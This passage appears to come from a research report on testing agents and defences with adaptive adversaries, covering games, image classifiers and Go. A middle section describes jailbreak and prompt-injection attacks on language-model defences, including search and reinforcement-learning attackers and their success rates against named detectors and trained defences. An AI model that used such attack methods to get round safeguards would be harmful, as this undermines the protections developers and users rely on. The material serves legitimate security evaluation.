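An untrained adversary may succeed too rarely to learn, so an evaluator with full access can start the adversary as a copy of the agent. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) did this in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, for a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. One player was the adversary and the other six were copies of the frozen agent. The players' scores add up to 100%, so before any further training the adversary would average one seventh, or 14.3%. Training became unstable when the adversary's play grew too predictable, so they also rewarded it for keeping some randomness.

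A copy also starts with the agent's habits, so it may never try the unusual moves that would expose them. Wang and colleagues hoped to avoid this risk with a random start. The Pokémon results below show that the problem doesn't always occur.

The one-against-six design also changes the meaning of exploitability, which becomes how much a single player can gain by departing from the strategy that everyone else follows, averaged over the seven seats. An agent could do well on this measure and still struggle when the other six players are different agents. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) found a similar asymmetry with DORA, an agent trained without human games. Agents based on human play did extremely poorly alone against six copies of DORA, but a lone DORA also underperformed among six human-like agents. They took this as strong evidence that Diplomacy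 has several incompatible equilibria. A buying agent is more likely to be in the lone DORA's position, surrounded by agents from other developers, and testing one exploiter against six copies of the agent doesn't cover that case.

### Attacking an imitation of a slow agent

Gray and colleagues wanted to test an agent called SearchBot. On every turn, it searches for a better move than that of its *blueprint*, a network trained to imitate human players. The search usually takes at least a minute, even at the fastest settings. A million turns at that speed would take a single machine almost two years, so training an exploiter against SearchBot was not feasible.

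Instead, they recorded games that SearchBot played against itself and trained a network to reproduce its moves. The imitation, SearchBot-clone, needs only one pass through the network per turn. The exploiter trained against SearchBot-clone scored at least 42%, and the one trained against the blueprint scored at least 54%. A break-even score would be 14.3%.

The 42% could understate or overstate how exploitable SearchBot is, by an unknown amount. The best possible exploiter would score at least 42% against the clone, but the clone is a weaker player than SearchBot and probably easier to exploit. Gray and colleagues describe the result as a likely upper bound on what a similar exploiter would have achieved against SearchBot itself. That seems reasonable, but it assumes that SearchBot has no weaknesses that the clone lacks. For example, SearchBot's search assumes that all players will follow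 the blueprint after the current turn, and an opponent who breaks that assumption might gain something that a test on the clone would not show.

An evaluator can recover a proper lower bound by training the exploiter against the imitation and then scoring it against the real agent. Playing a few hundred games against the real agent is feasible even if playing a few million is not. Timbers and colleagues rely on the same principle when they use an imitation for planning.

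Gray and colleagues also invited two leading human players, the winner and runner-up of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses. Over 35 games against each agent, the humans averaged 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. They conclude in the abstract that SearchBot "is unexploitable by expert humans", which is consistent with these games. But such experts seem to be a weak test, since the trained exploiter scored more than twice as much against the blueprint as they did. Their failure against SearchBot therefore doesn't show that a trained exploiter would also fail.

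### Two tests from 2025

Solly plays a reduced version of Liar's Poker, in which players hold three digits each and bid on how often a digit appears across all hands. In the two-player game, its developers could compare trained exploiters with opponents that had no special training against Solly. These are Solly's winnings, in units per 100 hands:

| Opponent | Hands | Solly's winnings | Standard error |
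|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | +19 | 3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | +9 | 3 |
| Elite human players | 100 | −4 | 10 |
| Trained exploiter | 1,000 | −12 | 3 |

Solly clearly beat the language models. The human sample is too small to tell whether Solly was ahead or behind. Only the trained exploiter exposed a weakness in Solly.

In the three-player game, Solly's developers trained one exploiter for each seat, with two frozen copies of Solly in the other seats. Each exploiter had a small network and trained for one million steps. The exploiters earned about 1.0 unit per round against a Solly that had barely begun training, and about 0.25 against later versions. A player who wins every round with a successful bid earns 2 units per round. The developers also tried a network with layers four times as large, which did no better. This makes it less likely that the small network limited the exploiters'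 earnings, but a longer run or a different algorithm might still have earned more.

Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) included exploitation tests in *VGC-Bench*, a public benchmark for competitive Pokémon battles, in which each player commands a team of six creatures. They trained exploiters against the highest-rated agent from each of four training conditions, which used 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams. Like those four agents, the exploiters started from a network trained to imitate human players, so that they would win some early games to learn from. After three million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of their games against all four agents.

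The agent trained on a single team had also played against people. It won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against an expert who had qualified for the World Championships. So an agent that sometimes beat an expert could still lose almost every game to an opponent trained to beat it. The players did notice dips in its play, and strong players could beat it after enough games in a row.

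A 100% win rate against all four agents also means the test can't rank them. The number of training steps an exploiter needs to win reliably might separate them better.

### Why the result is only a lower bound

No adversary, including a retrained one, can win more in expectation than a best response. Sampling noise can still push a measured average above the true value, so Lisý and Bowling use the lower end of the confidence interval for their main claim that every competition bot was exploitable for at least 3.18 big blinds per hand.

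Nothing comparable limits how far the estimate can fall short. The adversary may lack the right actions, as with the full-card bot, or it may predict the agent's replies badly, or it may never find the exploit. A seller can easily miss the exploit in the buyer that pays any price after five refusals. If the seller starts out refusing half of all offers, it gets past the fifth refusal with the buyer still there in about 2% of its practice deals. In the rest, refusing gains it nothing and sometimes loses the sale, so it may learn to accept earlier and earlier. Once it refuses only one offer in ten, it gets that far in about six deals per million.

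The evaluator would then see the seller's profit level off at 20 euros, although the best response earns 35. A buyer that never pays more than 60 would produce the same curve.

One quick check is to compare the adversary with a copy of the agent. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a copy breaks even on average, so an adversary that does worse has failed, however good the agent is. Local best response failed this check when it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand to the full-card bot. The human experts who averaged 5.7% against SearchBot also failed, since a copy of SearchBot would have averaged 14.3%. An adversary that starts as a copy passes before any training, so it should be judged by how much it improves from there.

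Lower bounds also make it hard to compare agents. Solly's exploiters earned less against later versions, and its developers conclude that Solly became harder to exploit. They may be right, but the exploiters would also have earned less if the later versions had weaknesses that take more than a million steps to find. The same ambiguity applies to the chess exploiter that beat an early version of a program but found nothing to exploit in later ones. Angliss and colleagues advise evaluators to run several trials whenever the exploiter wins less than 100% of its games. Further trials can only raise the bound, and they are most useful if they differ in more than the random seed, for example in the starting network or the set of allowed actions.

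## What did attacks on classifiers and language models show about fixed tests?

Security researchers have studied the weaknesses of fixed tests for years, first with image classifiers and more recently with language models. An image classifier is a network that labels pictures, for example as "cat" or "truck". An *adversarial example* is a picture that an attacker has altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but that the classifier now mislabels. Researchers proposed many defences and reported good results against existing attacks. Others then designed attacks specifically for these defences, and most of the defences failed.

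Such an attack is an *adaptive attack*, the security counterpart of a retrained adversary. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as one that the attacker builds after the defender has fully specified the defence. The attacker can use everything known about the defence and is limited only by the threat model, which sets out what an attacker may see and change.

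### How defences of image classifiers failed

The usual attack on a classifier starts from a picture x with correct label y and repeats a small step:

x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)))

L measures the classifier's error, and its gradient ∇L shows which way to change each pixel to increase that error. The step size is α. Proj pulls back any pixel that has moved beyond a set limit, often 8 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Even a standard attack therefore computes new pictures for each model, but its method stays fixed, including the assumption that following the gradient leads to a mistake. A defence can make that assumption false without making the classifier more robust.

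Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors for adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, one detector caught 98.5% of the examples made by an attacker who didn't know it was there. An attacker who optimised the images to fool both the classifier and the detector succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion. Keeping the detector's parameters secret made little difference, since an attacker who knew only its design and practised on their own copy succeeded 98% of the time.

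Some of the original tests were also weak, even for fixed tests. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers believed against a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade detectors. One detector that had caught 99% of simple attacks caught 81% of the stronger ones, while also flagging 28% of ordinary pictures.

A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference, whose developers claimed they could withstand a fully informed attacker but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient the standard attack follows was missing, random or numerically useless. To attack these defences, they approximated the missing gradients and averaged the random ones. One of the seven resized and padded each picture at random. Its developers had tested it against an attack that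 used a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. When Athalye and colleagues optimised the attack over the whole range of patterns, accuracy fell to zero.

By 2020, developers tested nearly every new defence with an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke all thirteen defences they examined, using only well-known tools. Many developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Such an attack is no longer adaptive and works like another attack in a fixed suite.

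| Study | Defences examined | How the researchers chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detectors | From the first seven papers proposing detectors | Evaded all 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | All defences of this type at one conference | Broke 6 completely and 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | Picked to illustrate different ideas | Broke all 13 |

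The 2018 result is probably the best guide to how often defences failed, because Athalye and colleagues did not choose defences that looked easy to break. The two defences that held up both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the better one kept 47% accuracy under attack. This method, adversarial training, has remained the main exception to the failures. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still robust in practice, but hard to scale to large models and weak against kinds of attack not covered in training.

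### Signs that the attack is at fault

An adaptive attack or a retrained adversary may fail only because the attacker made a mistake. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on one detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the pictures. They found that the numbers in their objective varied too much in size for the optimisation to work. They changed the objective and evaded this detector too.

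Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack used to test a defence is faulty. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is faulty. An attacker with full access to the model should also do at least as well as one without it. One defence failed this second check in its developers' own results, keeping 80% accuracy under their fully informed attack but only 67% on pictures altered to fool a different model. A better attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

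They also recommend combining attacks picture by picture. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on pictures 1 to 40 out of 100, and another on pictures 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, so the lowest accuracy in the suite is 60%. But an attacker who can choose the better attack for each picture lowers accuracy to 30%, because the classifier gets only pictures 71 to 100 right under both. Combining the results this way gives a tighter bound on worst-case accuracy without running more attacks.

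### AutoAttack, a standard procedure run on every model

Good adaptive attacks take skill, and Nicholas Carlini is an author of all three studies in the table. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that anyone could run. Their *AutoAttack* combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two follow the gradient and adjust their step size automatically, a third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth uses no gradients. AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four attacks fail.

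AutoAttack lies between a fixed suite and an adaptive attack. It computes new adversarial images for every model, but its objectives and settings stay the same. The equivalent for co-players would be a standard training recipe that evaluators repeat for each agent, training new co-players against it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. An automatic test would have exposed many of the inflated claims. They presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it became the usual one. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard that scored more than 120 models with it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026)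 still calls it a popular benchmark.

Tramèr and colleagues had argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", and a recent type of defence supports their claim. It gives every real class a "dummy" partner and trains the classifier to put adversarial examples in the dummy class. When the classifier picks "dummy cat", the system outputs "cat". Suppose an attacked picture of a cat scores 1 for cat, 5 for dummy cat and 3 for dog. This counts as progress under AutoAttack's objective, because cat no longer has the highest score, but the system still outputs "cat".

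Let z_i be the score for class i, and let y′ be the dummy partner of the correct class y. AutoAttack aims for

z_y < the highest z_i over all classes i other than y,

while a real success requires

max(z_y, z_y′) < the highest z_i over all classes i other than y and y′.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that lowers both scores at once. On a standard set of small colour photographs, it reduced the measured accuracy of a leading dummy-class defence to 29.52%, compared with 58.61% under AutoAttack. The right objective seems to have mattered more than computing power. In another comparison, a version of the attack limited to 100 steps reduced accuracy to 35.60%, compared with 56.80% under AutoAttack.

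A standard method of training co-players could fail in the same way. Suppose it rewards the seller for the agreed price, and the buying agent often agrees to high prices but cancels before paying. The seller would learn to negotiate high prices but earn nothing from them. An evaluator who looked only at the money paid would think the buyer was safe, even if a seller rewarded for actual payments could exploit it.

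### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to make the model do something its developer forbids. In a *prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a seller could hide instructions to the buying agent in a product description.

Many developers tested their language-model defences with stored collections of attack texts. These tests are more rigid than those for image classifiers, because even the attacks stay the same from one model to the next. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and published the work at the USENIX Security conference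 in 2026.

They used four families of attacker:

- **Gradient-based attackers** adapt the method used on pictures to text. They are unreliable because text consists of separate words and cannot change by tiny amounts.
- **Reinforcement-learning attackers** are language models that propose an attack, see the response and a score, and try again for five rounds. Training then favours whatever scored well.
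- **Search attackers** keep a pool of promising attempts, which one language model rewrites and another grades. They had up to 800 queries per case.
- **Human attackers** competed for $20,000 in prizes in an online contest with more than 500 participants.

They did not run every attacker on every defence, but chose the ones they thought most likely to succeed. These are the success rates of the automated attacks:

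| Approach | Defence | Adaptive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A secret check | Data Sentinel | Above 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
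| | MELON | 95% |

The attackers needed little knowledge of the defense. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about how MELON works, and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

The rates in the table are mostly for the models on which the attacks worked well. Nasr and colleagues also compared their search with a stored attack template from AgentDojo, a public test in which a language model handles tasks such as office messages and travel bookings. They used 80 cases and four models. The results for two of the models show why the choice of model matters:

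| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: stored template | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: stored template | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
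| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the template failed every time even with no defence, so a developer who added a defence and then measured a 0% attack success rate would have learned nothing about that defence. The template was more informative on Gemini, because PIGuard and MELON had the lowest attack success rates under both tests. But a single template is a small suite, and a larger collection might have been more informative.

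PIGuard's relative strength also came at a price. With it, Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

### Defences trained on existing attacks

Some of these defences resemble an agent tuned to its suite, because their developers used existing attacks to build them. Developers trained Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign and three of the detectors on such attacks, and optimised RPO's instructions against them.

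MetaSecAlign is a version of the Llama 3.3 70B model with extra training against injections. That training cut the stored template's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search attack's only from 100% to 96%. It also raised the median number of queries before the attacker's first success from 14 to 37.

MELON, which was not trained on known attacks, runs the model a second time with a different request and compares the two runs. The attack success rate against it still rose from 0% to 89% on Gemini, so training on known attacks cannot be the only reason that fixed tests mislead. Another reason is that the stored template was a weak attack.

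### What the human attackers added

The contestants collectively beat every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the search attack also tried. The search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people made separate attempts and the search ran only once. Among the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

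The share of successful submissions is harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 9.3% without a defence to 23.8% with PromptGuard. A plausible explanation is that different or more practised people attacked the defended version, since PromptGuard is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. In several challenges the share rounded to 0.0%, so a small sample of human attempts could easily have missed the weakness.

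### Attackers trained on each defended model

Later work included reinforcement-learning attackers when comparing defences. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) studied two ways to train a model to ignore injected instructions. BCT trains the model to give the same output with or without the injection. ACT trains it to have the same internal activations in both cases just before it starts to respond. Both methods used the same pairs of clean and attacked prompts.

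On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better than ACT in the static tests. In one test, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. Shah and colleagues then trained a new attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT, so a developer who relied on the static tests would have picked the weaker defence.

The 4.4% and 29.6% come from a different set of tasks than the adaptive results, which may explain part of this reversal. The reversal also occurred on only one of five models. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT resisted adaptive attacks better but lost accuracy on ordinary tasks, and on a Gemma model neither defence worked well. On two Qwen models, both methods had brought the success rate of static attacks close to zero, and only the adaptive test showed that ACT was stronger.

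*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful of six adaptive attacks, covering defences of all four types. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Across that model and a Llama model, the average gap was 15.8 percentage points.

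These gaps are much smaller than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and they may still overstate the effect of adaptation. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on 40 cases from a "vulnerable subset". Both kinds of attack should succeed more often on vulnerable cases. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap comes from adaptation.

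They also trained their own defence against a deliberately varied set of generated attacks. The six adaptive attacks succeeded against it 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on the other, which would be 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts if each attack ran on 40 cases. The result is promising, but Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences even though most of their developers had also run adaptive tests. An attack by an outside group would give stronger evidence of how well this defence works.

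### How far the comparison with co-players goes

In both fields, a developer releases a defence or an agent, and the attacker studies it before choosing what to do. This gives the attacker an advantage that no fixed test reproduces.

However, an attack on a picture is a single move, and the attacker can use the gradient to improve every pixel. A co-player acts over many moves and may see no benefit until the end, like the seller who has to refuse five times. Attacking a language model can be difficult in a similar way. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker did badly against Data Sentinel at first, then improved suddenly after it found a few attempts that partly worked.

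Co-player tests also lack one of the best checks from image research. An attacker who can change an image without limit must succeed, so if the attack fails, it is faulty. In a game, an adversary free to do anything within the rules can still fail against a perfect agent, which has no weaknesses to exploit. Evaluators therefore need other checks, such as testing the adversary on agents with known weaknesses.

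Success rates for attacks on classifiers and language models are also not quite comparable with those for retrained co-players. Attackers usually optimise separately for each picture or scenario, whereas a retrained co-player normally learns one policy and then plays fresh episodes with it. If each injection attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker with 800 attempts per case would succeed at least once in more than 99.9% of cases (1 − 0.99^800), while an attacker with one attempt would nearly always fail. How many attempts an evaluator should allow depends on where the agent will be used.

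Finally, people can disagree about what counts as a successful attack. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that it is harder to agree on whether text is harmful than on whether a picture has the wrong label. Evaluators often leave that judgement to another language model, which can make mistakes or be fooled by the same attack. A defence that uses the same judge to filter its outputs gets a perfect score, because the filter removes everything the judge would count as harmful. The attacker's limits are also harder to define for text, since a rule can cap the change to each pixel of an image but almost any text might be an attack.

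Games such as Go are closer to image classification in this respect, because the rules define both the legal moves and the winner. Bargaining in ordinary language is harder to score. An evaluator can measure how much the buying agent paid, but has to decide whether a seller who got a high price by bluffing exposed a weakness in the buyer or just bargained well.

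## Do agents trained against known adversaries withstand new ones?

A developer who learns of an exploit can train the agent against it. For example, if a buying agent pays any price after a seller refuses five times, the developer can train it with such a seller until it stops overpaying. Researchers test whether the repaired agent has become harder to exploit in general by training a new adversary against it.

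### Simulated robots

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this on simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*. In one game, a human-shaped runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner and its usual blocker had each trained for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker against it for only 20 million steps. The new blocker fell over and never got up, but it won 87% of its games, compared with 48% for the usual blocker.

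The adversarial blocker fell to the ground and won without touching the runner, which fell over by itself. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat this adversary 99% of the time, although it did worse against a normal blocker. So the adversary won by holding its body in positions that disrupted the runner's behavior. Unusual behavior alone was not enough, since blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of their games.

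Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against this adversary, whose win rate fell to about 10%. But when they froze the improved runner and trained new adversaries against it, these won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversaries lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner up.

The extra training also made the runner worse against its usual blocker. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the usual blocker. One trained against both did better, but the usual blocker beat it 57% of the time, up from 48% before the extra training.

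The adversary's switch to tripping gives some reason for optimism. Gleave and colleagues think the training protected the runner from being confused, which forced the adversary to make physical contact. If each round of training stops one kind of attack, enough rounds might stop them all. Later experiments with Go tested this idea over many more rounds.

### Go: practice on hand-made positions

Go should be a good setting for making an agent robust, because KataGo plays far better than any human, an opponent can only place stones or pass, and playing well doesn't conflict with resisting exploitation.

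Wang and colleagues' first adversary beat a version of KataGo that doesn't search ahead by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. They blocked this with a hard-coded rule against passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. When they trained a new adversary against the patched program, it learned their best-known attack, the *cyclic attack*. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

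How well these attacks work depends on how much KataGo searches. Researchers measure this in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. The December 2023 version is already superhuman at 64 visits. The cyclic adversary won 97% of its games against the 2022 version at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-made positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended networks, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

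In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained two adversaries against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had had a year of this practice. The first continued training from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. It won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits, again with a cyclic attack. The second started from an early snapshot of the original adversary, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack, and found a new weakness. It gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules against repeating an earlier board stop KataGo from capturing one back. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

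In February 2024, Wu added positions from two adversaries, gift and cyclic, to KataGo's training. The gift adversary's win rate fell from 91% to 0% against the May 2024 network, and the cyclic adversary's fell from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which won 75% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Tests using only the first two adversaries would have missed this weakness.

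### Go: nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's priority was a strong Go program, so he gave only a little practice time to the attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive version, called *iterated adversarial training*. They started from the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, and each round had two steps:

1. Train the network with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it stops improving against that adversary.
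2. Freeze the network and train the adversary further until it wins most games at a chosen search level or uses up its budget.

They did this nine times. Call the network after round n v_n and the adversary trained against it a_n, with a_0 as the original adversary. They then played every adversary against every network. With at least 16 visits, the usual winners follow this pattern, shown here for the first three rounds:

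| | a_0 | a_1 | a_2 | a_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v_1 | Network | Adversary | Adversary | Adversary |
| v_2 | Network | Network | Adversary | Adversary |
| v_3 | Network | Network | Network | Adversary |

Each network beats the adversaries that came before it, so it would pass a fixed suite of them, but it loses to the adversary trained against it and to later ones. The final network, v_9, beat all the earlier adversaries, but the adversary trained against it, a_9, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

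The exceptions were a_5, a_6 and a_8, three adversaries that did poorly even against the networks they were trained to beat. An evaluator who looked only at those pairings would have picked v_5, v_6 and v_8 as the most robust networks, but a_9 beat all three, even at high search. Tseng and colleagues think the weak adversaries were stuck in local minima, refining the first attack that partly worked instead of finding a better one. Two of them had fairly short training runs, but a_5 trained for longer than a_2 and a_3, both of which succeeded.

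This is a good reason to keep old agents as well as old adversaries. Playing a new adversary against earlier agents takes little compute compared with training it, and can show that an earlier agent passed its test only because the adversary it faced had failed to learn.

Tseng and colleagues also wanted a test that didn't depend on the chain of adversaries v_9 had practised with, so they trained two more adversaries directly against v_9, without using any of the networks in between. At 512 visits, one won 81% of its games and the other won 91%. Both still used cyclic attacks, though with different shapes of stones.

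These cyclic attacks all look much the same to a human player, and anyone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the others. Even an amateur can beat them by capturing the adversary's small inner group in time. The networks seem to have learned to recognise particular versions of the attack without learning this general defence.

As with the robots, the defence appears to have somewhat weakened ordinary play. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against v_9.

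### Go: a different architecture

KataGo and most other strong Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group of stones is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it matches top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

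The original cyclic adversary, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. After further training against it, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolutional networks are therefore not the cause of the vulnerability, or at least not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a network that plays only opponents with its own blind spot gets little training that would correct it.

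### What the attacks cost

No Go program of this kind is likely to be unbeatable, so it is useful to know how much an attacker has to spend. Tseng and colleagues define *training-compute robustness* for this purpose. For an agent π and a failure level p, it is

R_p(π) = the least training compute that produces an adversary able to beat π in at least a share 1 − p of games,

where the adversary may use no more compute per move than π does. Dividing by the compute used to train π gives a relative figure. An attack that works gives an upper bound on R_p, because a cheaper one may exist. For example, the gift adversary won 91% of its games after training with 6% as much compute as its target, so the December 2023 network's relative robustness at p = 0.09 is at most 6%.

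Training a second copy of π takes as much compute as training π, and the copy wins half its games against π, so the relative compute figure at p = 0.5 cannot exceed 100%.

| Network attacked | Adversary | Network's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of the network's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| | | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
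| May 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| v_9, nine rounds | a_9 | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | First separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
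| | Second separate adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

These are Tseng and colleagues' figures. Wang and colleagues put the original adversary's share at 14% because they estimated KataGo's training compute to be lower.

These shares include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The cyclic adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics chip), but only 293 of those went into the new training. An attacker who already had the earlier adversary would need about 0.7% of the network's compute instead of 9%. The transformer's 467% also looks less reassuring, because most of it went into the original adversary. The further training took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer itself.

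The first separate adversary used 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of the more than 28,000 used for v_9 but about a fifth of the roughly 6,600 that the defence added. The other 21,700 or so went into ordinary KataGo training before the defence began.

### What the defences gained

The defended networks were still harder to beat than the undefended one when they searched a lot. At 4,096 visits, the best adversaries won 47% to 75% of games against the defended networks and 97% against the undefended network. The undefended network lost more often with 10 million visits than any defended KataGo network did with 65,536.

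The two adversaries trained separately against v_9 show the same effect. At 4,096 visits, their win rates fell to 4% and 5%, and further training didn't seem to help. But v_9 is still vulnerable at that visit count, since a_9 won most of its games there. Training progress is also hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary made little headway for a few hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search.

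Another gain was that defending against a known attack took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the network took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help most. But each round of defence needs a new attack to train on, so the developer has to keep searching for attacks, while an attacker needs only one that the developer hasn't found.

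The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. That month, KataGo's developers began releasing a larger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues didn't attack, so their results don't show how easily a current version of KataGo could be beaten.

### Training against a population

Perhaps these defences failed because the agent met too few kinds of opponent. Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested this in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* by training one agent against many opponents at once. The opponents differed only in their random starting points, and each trained for as long as the agent did. Larger versions of the idea, such as the league used to train the StarCraft II program AlphaStar, also give opponents different goals.

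In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. Czempin and Gleave trained each agent for 25 million steps and then trained new adversaries against it. When the agent had learned by self-play, an adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating it. When the agent had trained against a population of 80 opponents, the adversary needed almost twice as many steps, but this defence took 81 times as much compute as self-play.

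Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents. The average score of adversaries attacking the self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, apparently because their training was unstable. An evaluator who compared only the final adversaries, after 50 million steps, would have ranked the self-play agents as more robust than the population-trained ones. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by saving each adversary's best version and testing it again in fresh games.

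The defence needed far fewer opponents in a second game, Simple Push, in which one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to work it out. Training against two opponents made the agent clearly more robust, and training against sixteen was no better. An adversary then had to train for at least as long as the agent to do better than the agent's usual opponents. Czempin and Gleave think two opponents were enough because the game allows only a handful of broad strategies. If they are right, the number of opponents a developer needs depends on how many different ways there are to exploit the agent. For a buying agent that bargains in ordinary language, there could be a very large number of ways.

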